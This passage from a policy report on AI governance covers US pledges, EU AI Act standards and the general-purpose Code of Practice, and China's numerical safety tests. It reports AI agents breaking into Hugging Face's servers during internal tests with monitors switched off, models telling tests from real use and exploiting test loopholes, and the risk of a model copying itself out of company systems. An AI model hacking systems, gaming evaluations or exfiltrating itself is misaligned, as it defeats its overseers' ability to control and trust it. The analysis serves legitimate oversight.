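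However, the review is a narrow check on reliability. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon. The order sets no procedure for cases where the government finds a serious problem but the developer still wants to release the model. Access begins when a model is nearly ready, so the review would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a company's internal tests and mostly involved a model the company never meant to release.

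The shortening of the review period to 30 days suggests that the companies had considerable influence. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a draft leaked in May proposed 90 days, and quotes a consultant who says that Trump delayed signing it after industry objections. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. Both accounts can be right if the length of the review was one of the few things that changed, but it was the part that mattered most to developers who wanted to release quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order after Trump signed it.

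Officials had 60 days to work out the details with developers, and they roughly met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House had still not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability, since a published test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But because the whole framework is secret, customers and journalists cannot hold companies to its terms. Only the government can object when a company breaks a promise, and it has not given itself the power to punish the company.

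### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document that the White House calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" here means AI.

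Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

- Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
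- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The four points fit what went wrong at OpenAI fairly well. Its monitors were off during the hacking tests, and the second point would have made someone outside the testing team responsible for noticing. Two employees raised concerns with executives who were anxious to release on time. A board committee with its own auditor would have had another source of information. Whether this would have worked depends on who sat on the committee and how much the auditor could see.

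The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball observes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to pursue a company for breaking its promises to the public. The four points also do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings, so customers and rivals may learn nothing new.

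Opinions differed on how much the agreement had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described it as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

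The pledge had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines are an improvement because from 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. It is much harder to check whether the auditor is any good, particularly when the company chooses and pays it.

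### Self-regulation as finance practises it

American stockbrokers also regulate themselves, but their system is much stricter. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by the industry, so it can't quit over a rule it dislikes and keep trading. The authority writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and supervises the authority.

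A draft executive order proposed an industry body for AI on this model. The two instruments the White House adopted in 2026, the June order and the September accord, do not create such a body. The companies hold meetings under the accord, but they can stop attending, and nobody can fine or expel them.

The financial model has clear attractions for AI. An industry body can pay salaries that a government can't match and revise a technical rule in months. Compulsory membership would bind rivals at the same time, which is what Alpha and Beta need. The main danger of the model is that companies would write rules to suit themselves. With around half a dozen leading developers, the body would depend for its income on the few firms it was supposed to discipline, and those firms could also use its rules to keep out smaller competitors. In finance, the government supervisor partly guards against this.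 An AI body would also need a supervisor with enough expertise to recognise a weak rule, but governments are short of that expertise.

### The case for pledges, and the case against

The best practical argument for pledges is speed. The September accord came about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Congress had passed nothing by then. The Dumfries House Principles, ten promises about keeping AI development centred on people, took two months to negotiate after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reported in December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. But companies don't always act quickly on what they sign. More than a year after most of the companies had signed the 2023 pledge, only two of the 16, Anthropic and OpenAI, could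 show that they had tested for all the risks it listed.

Pledges also leave companies free to experiment. Nobody in 2023 knew the best way to test a frontier model, and a law that prescribed one method might have locked in a poor one. Wang and colleagues add that a company under a voluntary measure can pursue goals other than minimising its legal risk. But the same freedom lets a company choose the least demanding version of a promise, as companies did with their flaw-reporting programmes. Flexibility is most valuable when companies publish their results, so that other companies can copy what works and legislators can learn from it.

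A third advantage is reach. The sixteen companies in Seoul came from six countries, including China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and no single legislature has authority over all of them at home. A pledge that includes a Chinese developer partly answers the objection that American restraint only helps China, though a Chinese company's compliance is no easier to verify than an American one's. The September accord lacks this advantage because it covers six companies, all of them American. It also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023 and in Seoul.

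Critics complain most often that pledges are vague. Most are, but governments can fix this with better drafting. A separate White House pledge of 2024, against the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, gave companies different duties according to the services they ran. The December deadlines for auditors show that even a loosely worded accord can become more precise later. But a company that can see exactly what a promise will require may decline to sign it, so a government with no other means of pressure may have to choose between a vague pledge with many signatures and a clear one with few.

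Some critics fear that pledges do harm by making legislation seem unnecessary. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the dangers. A weak pledge is worse than none if politicians would otherwise have passed a good law. In Washington in 2026 no such law was on offer, so the main alternative to the pledge was doing nothing. The argument is stronger where a legislature is ready to act and companies offer promises instead.

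The hardest objection to answer is that companies can withdraw their commitments without anyone's consent. They usually do so by revising a document, and they do it when competition is fiercest, which is when the commitments matter most. Government requirements can be withdrawn too, as defenders of voluntary commitments can point out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But a statute is harder to repeal than an executive order. Publishing the old and new versions of a commitment side by side, with reasons for the changes, would at least let the public see when a company weakens it. To deter companies from doing so, a legislature has to penalize them for breaking published commitments and set a minimum standard that every revision must meet.

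## Technical standards and product approval

Legislators who want to set minimum requirements for AI systems rarely know enough to write the tests themselves. EU legislators usually state an aim in law and leave the detail to a technical standard, an agreed document that sets out requirements or test methods for a product or process. The EU has long regulated toys and lifts this way, and the AI Act extends the approach to high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights if they fail. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the covered uses, along with AI built into products such as medical devices. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models already apply.

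### From Article 15 to a test

Suppose a company sells software that picks out suitable candidates from job applications. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the software to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. Accuracy means how often the software is right. Robustness means how well it copes with errors, faults and unexpected inputs, such as an application with an unusual layout. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, contains no figure for either. The developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the software is and how they measured this, but the article doesn't say which measure to use.

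How well a system scores can depend on the measure used. If 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 are suitable, software that rejects everyone is right about 900 of them. Its accuracy is 90%, but it finds none of the suitable candidates, so it scores zero on the share of them it finds. A developer that may choose its own measure can declare the more favourable one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

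Standards are supposed to fill these gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how they are written and approved. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. Commission officials observe its meetings but do not write the text. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

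A developer that follows a listed standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning its system counts as complying with the parts of the act that the standard covers unless an authority can prove otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show compliance another way.

Presuming that a developer who follows a technical standard complies with the law can make enforcement easier or harder. If the standard clearly requires a particular test, an authority can quickly show that a developer relying on the standard skipped it, which makes a fine more likely. But a developer can follow a weak standard fully, sell an unreliable system and leave the authority to prove that the system breaks the law.

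Before the hiring software goes on sale, the developer itself must assess whether it meets the requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that among the act's listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. Outside assessors also check some AI in products, such as medical devices, that must already pass safety checks under other laws.

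Most stand-alone high-risk systems therefore go through little that could be called product approval. A medicine regulator sees the evidence before a drug goes on sale, but the authority responsible for hiring software may not look at it until someone complains. As in the worked example, an authority that waits until something goes wrong can fine only a few of the careless developers.

### Good management and good results

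The best-known AI standards concern how a company organises its work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to have policies for AI, give named people responsibility for them, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. Companies can hire a certification body to confirm that they meet it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary guidance that sorts similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Neither document sets a minimum level of performance that an AI system must reach.

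A company can therefore satisfy either of them and still ship an unreliable product. Suppose the developer of the hiring software tests it and finds that it misses 40% of suitable candidates. Staff record the result, a risk committee decides that customers will accept it, a manager signs the decision, and the company schedules a review for next year. An auditor who checks the company's management finds every step in order, even though the software is no better than when it was tested.

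Checks on Article 15 can also drift towards confirming that records exist rather than that the system works well. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, opens its list of checks with yes-or-no questions, including whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record and whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. These questions are sensible, but a system with a very high error rate passes the first if that rate is on record.

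A law that aims at reliability needs management standards as well as performance standards, because some failures arise from how people work together rather than from the system itself. The OpenAI team that handled the July outage could not have learned from a performance test what another team had seen in May. A rule that staff must log such observations and pass them to whoever handles the next incident might have given the team that information.

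The first standard published in support of the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the act requires, so it asked for a new standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the result in July 2026. The standard gives developers a framework for controlling and documenting their work, but publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the act. The Commission must first review the standard, and it must be listed in the Official Journal. Shortly before publication, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still marked it "Not Harmonized". Following the standard also does not show how often a developer's system, such as hiring software, gives correct results.

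### Why the European standards are late

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver them by August 2025 but postponed delivery to 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The standards on performance have moved more slowly than those on management. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the committee expected in December 2025 to release a draft covering accuracy and robustness for public comment in February 2026. Accuracy and robustness have since become separate standards. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for robustness.

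The table also gives the stages of three other standards. The stages for risk management and bias come from CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and the stage for logging comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Standard | Stage reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July |
| Risk management | Draft EN 18228 | Open for public comment until the end of July |
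| Logging of events | Draft EN 18229-1 | Sent for public comment in May |
| Bias | Draft EN 18283 | Working draft circulated in March |
| Accuracy | Draft EN 18229-4 | Separate project from August |
| Robustness | Draft EN 18229-5 | Separate project from August |

At the end of October, CEN-CENELEC published an item on the committee's latest meeting under the heading "Final stretch before the publication of harmonized standards". Publication may be close, but the Commission reviews the standards only after they are published.

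Part of the delay arises because a standard requires agreement among many parties. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, warned in 2024 that writing one from scratch can take a long time. Commission officials also told the committee in November 2025 that a shortage of expertise explained much of the delay, according to ETUC. In *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, asks people who know about robustness or accuracy to join.

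More experts would not solve the scientific problem. The European Files says requirements are hard to define for some topics, such as trustworthiness, because these topics still lack maturity or scientific consensus. Engineers agree on how to test whether a lift cable will hold a given weight, but not on how to show that a language model will behave well on inputs nobody has thought of. The committee and its international counterparts are working on methods for parts of the problem, such as evaluating systems that process images or language and using statistics to assess how robust a neural network is. Developers can use these methods to measure their systems, but the result a system must achieve has to be decided separately.

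A general accuracy standard will probably not make that decision. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector. A single pass mark is unlikely to suit both hiring software and a system that controls a water supply. The standard will more likely require developers to choose a suitable measure, test against it properly and justify the level they reach. That would stop the developer in the example from declaring 90% accuracy for software that rejects everyone, but the developer would still decide how many missed candidates are acceptable.

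### Who writes the standards

Most of the people who understand AI systems best work for companies that sell them, so standards committees need industry experts. As with self-regulation, those companies may write requirements they already meet. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so replacing "shall" with "should" turns a duty into advice. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings where such wording is decided, while consumer groups and small firms struggle to send anyone.

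The Commission's request for the standards requires measures to help smaller companies and civil society take part. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Consumers, trade unions and small businesses each had an organisation representing them there, and several non-profit groups also attended, but attending does not guarantee equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since examined the Commission's role.

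The Commission can reject a weak draft. In 2025 it found that a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so the drafting team had to rewrite much of it. This is the best evidence that the committee cannot write whatever it likes, although the rewrite took time when the committee was already short of it.

Attempts to speed up standard-setting can leave fewer people doing the drafting. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also said that a draft could skip the usual final vote if the public consultation went well. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious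 unintended consequences. Their complaint has force because outsiders can object only during the slow stages. But without these measures, there would have been no standards when the law took effect.

### The postponement

The EU's Digital Omnibus eventually postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement mainly to late standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

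There was a reasonable case for waiting, because without a standard even a conscientious developer would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and authorities in 27 countries could have reached different answers. But the burden of waiting falls largely on other people. Job applicants have no say in when a standards committee finishes its work, and they must now wait 16 months longer for the act's protections.

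The final law sets fixed dates for the duties to start, so they will begin even if the accuracy standard is unfinished, unless legislators amend the law again. This is better than the Commission's first proposal, which would have tied the start to the availability of standards and other support. That would have given companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly.

Developers can still gain from releasing early. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long, but a developer in November 2027 would still have a reason to hurry its product out and then avoid a major redesign, even one that made the system more reliable.

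The Omnibus also took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. That is legally correct, since a standard only helps to show compliance with a duty that the law must first impose.

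### China's numerical requirements

China has gone much further in setting numerical requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, but officials can use it when they register AI services that could influence public opinion, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

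The central requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. The first group of risks covers content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services such as medical information.

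An appendix to the standard, included for reference, explains how to test this. The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks at least 1,000. The model has to reach 90% on both checks.

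A separate test for refusals uses one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. The tester asks at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing everything.

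A random sample of 1,000 questions is large enough for this purpose. A model that would acceptably answer 85% of all such questions would almost never reach 90% on the sample, though a model at 89% would pass a single check about one time in six. The 90% threshold is also stricter than it looks, because the questions are designed to elicit prohibited content and the test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. In ordinary use, the failure rate should be well below 10%.

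But the score barely measures reliability. Only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers, and they apply to sensitive services. With the minimum of 20 questions each, they make up 40 of the 2,000 questions, so a model could fail all 40 and still score 98% on the whole bank. The standard requires developers to take technical measures to improve accuracy and reliability in general, but it sets no pass rate for them. The assessor checks that the company's documents include such measures, so this part of China's standard is a check on management too.

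All the pass rates also measure only a model's answers to questions. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers during a task would lose no marks unless it also wrote something prohibited.

Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft this standard, alongside universities and state bodies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China text that the stricter measures can be enforced, because China's AI companies compete fiercely and release new models rapidly.

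The monthly updates are the part most worth copying. A fixed test loses value once developers know it, because they can train a model to pass it without improving the model much in other respects. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. If the developer uses the same questions both times, a better score may show only that the model has learned those questions. A harder problem, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

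A standards body can keep a standard useful for longer by specifying the test method and letting the questions change. The standard would set the number of questions, the sampling method and the required score, while an independent body kept the current questions secret and replaced them regularly. Otherwise, a European standard that takes three years to write could contain tests that were obsolete before it was published. In November 2026, CEN and CENELEC approved a faster kind of document, the European Agile Specification, which could help if the Commission accepts it for the AI Act.

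### The precedent of the electricity grid

American electricity companies once followed reliability standards by choice. An industry association, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, wrote the standards, but it could not fine a company for ignoring them. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the standards mandatory and introduced penalties for violating them.

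Christopher Covino, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls the result a good model for AI. The industry association still writes and enforces the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a government agency, approves them and can request new ones. The standards now cover dangers from cyberattacks to solar storms. Covino suggests that the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum could grow into a similar body. He expects the companies to prefer the present arrangement but thinks they might accept this one as the lesser evil. He also wants a technically competent agency to oversee them and guard against lax standards.

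The precedent shows that a government can turn an industry's voluntary rules into law without starting from scratch. There was good reason to do so, because grid companies share one network, and a company that neglects its lines can black out its neighbours' customers. The attack on Hugging Face was the same kind of externality.

The comparison with power grids is weaker on measurement. Engineers can read a grid's voltage and frequency from moment to moment and simulate whether it would keep running after the sudden loss of any one major line or power station, a long-standing test of reliability. Nobody has an equivalent test for a general-purpose AI model. Grids also change slowly enough for a rule to stay useful for years, while AI developers release new models every few months. When a grid fails, everyone in the area knows at once, whereas OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack.

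Many companies that run power lines also face little competition, because they are regional monopolies and can recover the cost of meeting a standard through regulated charges. Alpha and Beta, the developers in the race example, each risk losing out if the other releases first, so they would have a stronger motive to weaken any standard that slowed them down.

Even with these advantages, the grid's first mandatory reliability standards took effect only in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. The industry had been writing such standards for decades before that, but AI developers and governments would have to write most of theirs before making them mandatory.

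## The European Union's duties on developers of general-purpose models

The EU postponed its rules on hiring software and other high-risk systems, but its duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. No technical standard supports these duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For now, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

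Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The extra time matters little for frontier models, which developers replace every few months.

### What every developer must do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for which models the rules cover. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only play chess would not count, even if its training took ten times as much computing. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act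 with final authority.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act sets out four duties for all developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model and the results, and show it to the authorities on request. They must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

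The duty to inform businesses improves reliability most. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model is now entitled to learn the model's limits. If the developer doesn't disclose them, the bank can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The Office has opened a channel for complaints from such businesses, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the full test results go to the authorities and not to the bank, so the bank still can't easily tell which of two developers tested more carefully.

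### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the businesses and products that use them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of how many people the model reaches or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For example, a model would pose a systemic risk if it could help amateurs shut down hospitals' computers, but not if it only sometimes misstated a bank's fees.

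The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must amend this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still shows the original figure.

MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that the Commission was preparing to update the threshold and that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models were expected to pass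 the threshold within months. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that about 18 notable models had passed it by May 2026.

A computing threshold measures how much computing a developer used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will cross the threshold, and as training methods improve, dangerous models may stay below it. The act allows for both errors by letting the Commission designate a smaller model and letting the developer of a larger one argue that it poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The threshold's great advantage is that a developer can apply it before training starts, when it knows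 roughly how much computing it will use but not yet what the model will be able to do.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The article specifies very little about how to do these things. CSIS explains that legislators left the detail to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

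The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, which came out in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all developers. The third, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, concerns only models with systemic risk. Three chairs and six vice-chairs led its drafting over nine months (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies and other interested parties took part in the process, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the result "co-designed by AI stakeholders" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

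### One model from training to release

Suppose Alpha, one of the rival developers in the race example, has signed the Code. It plans a model with 400 billion parameters (another word for weights) and will train it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so Alpha will need about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

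That is nearly five times the threshold. Alpha must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering this, as *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The AI Office should therefore hear about the model long before customers do.

Alpha must adopt a safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It must cover four risks: that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enables large cyberattacks, or manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose control of it. Alpha must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to infrastructure or privacy.

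For each of the four risks, Alpha defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a model enters the second tier for cyberattacks if it can break into a realistic copy of a company's network in 20% of attempts, and Alpha will release a second-tier model only to customers it has vetted. Alpha must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it.

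During training, Alpha runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time the amount of computing used doubles. It does the full assessment before releasing the model. Alpha's testers must try at least as hard as a real attacker to bring out the model's abilities, and must have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most such tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless Alpha looked early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

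The model breaks into the test network in 17% of attempts. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can miss abilities, and Alpha has chosen five percentage points. Without the margin, Alpha could have released the model to everyone, but adding it brings the figure to 22%, so Alpha treats the model as second-tier and releases it only to vetted customers.

By the day of release, Alpha must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision to release the model. It contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, any reports from outside evaluators, and the conditions under which Alpha's reasoning would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes Alpha is acting in good faith, Alpha may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it has already sent its main reasons for going ahead. Alpha does not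 need permission to release the model, so an official may first read the report after customers have started using it.

After release, Alpha must monitor the model, report serious incidents within days, and normally send an updated report every six months while the model is among Alpha's most capable. It must also give some independent researchers free access, and in most cases it can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

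Throughout, Alpha has to protect the model from theft. The attackers it must defend against include a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so Alpha must also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

Many of these steps would make a model more reliable, but the Code treats unreliability only as a possible source of systemic risk. If Alpha's model regularly gives customers wrong answers that could never cause large-scale harm, this part of the law doesn't require Alpha to improve the answers.

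### Signing, refusing and signing in part

Signatories can show that they comply with the act by following the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, so Alpha has weaker legal protection than the hiring-software company will have once the standards that apply to it are ready.

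The Commission lists 28 organisations that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

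Refusing to sign the Code of Practice doesn't remove any legal duty. If Alpha's rival Beta doesn't sign, it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of complying, and the European Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Beta should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how Beta works. Lawyers quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* say the Code leaves important questions open for companies in this position. That uncertainty gives companies a reason to sign, and it means the Code will probably become the standard for judging even developers that rejected it.

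### Whether a developer can fail to "assess and mitigate"

Alpha made most of the important choices itself, including the 20% limit, the five-point margin, the test network, the outside evaluators and the safeguards for a second-tier model. Beta could choose a limit of 50% and release a far more dangerous model to everyone.

The AI Office can dispute any of these choices. The Code requires tiers, margins and safeguards to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and often requires methods to be at least "state of the art". If Beta's limit is much higher than every other developer's, the AI Office can ask why. If the answer is poor, the office can demand changes and ultimately fine Beta, and Beta can go to court.

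Some failures would be easy to prove. A developer plainly breaks the rules if it doesn't notify the Commission or never evaluates its model, and a signatory departs from the Code if it sends no Model Report or releases a model that its own framework classes as unacceptable. Officials can point to the gap these failures leave in the record, so the chance of a fine should be fairly high.

It is much harder to prove that a developer assessed and mitigated a risk badly. Article 55 doesn't state how low the risk must be afterwards, so a developer that has run some tests and added some safeguards can argue that it has complied. The AI Office would have to show that the work fell short of what a competent developer would do. This is easiest when other developers do better. If the whole industry neglects the same danger, the AI Office can compare the developer's work only with academic research.

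The Hugging Face attack shows what such an argument might look like. OpenAI, which had signed the Code, had left its monitors off during the hacking tests. The Code mentions monitoring a model's inputs and outputs only as an example of a safeguard, so OpenAI did not break an explicit rule. The AI Office would have to argue that monitoring was "appropriate" for models this good at hacking. It would have a strong case, since OpenAI already used the same monitors on most of its internal coding agents.

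### Models that stay inside the company

But the act may not cover all the models in that attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the one that did most of the damage. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release.

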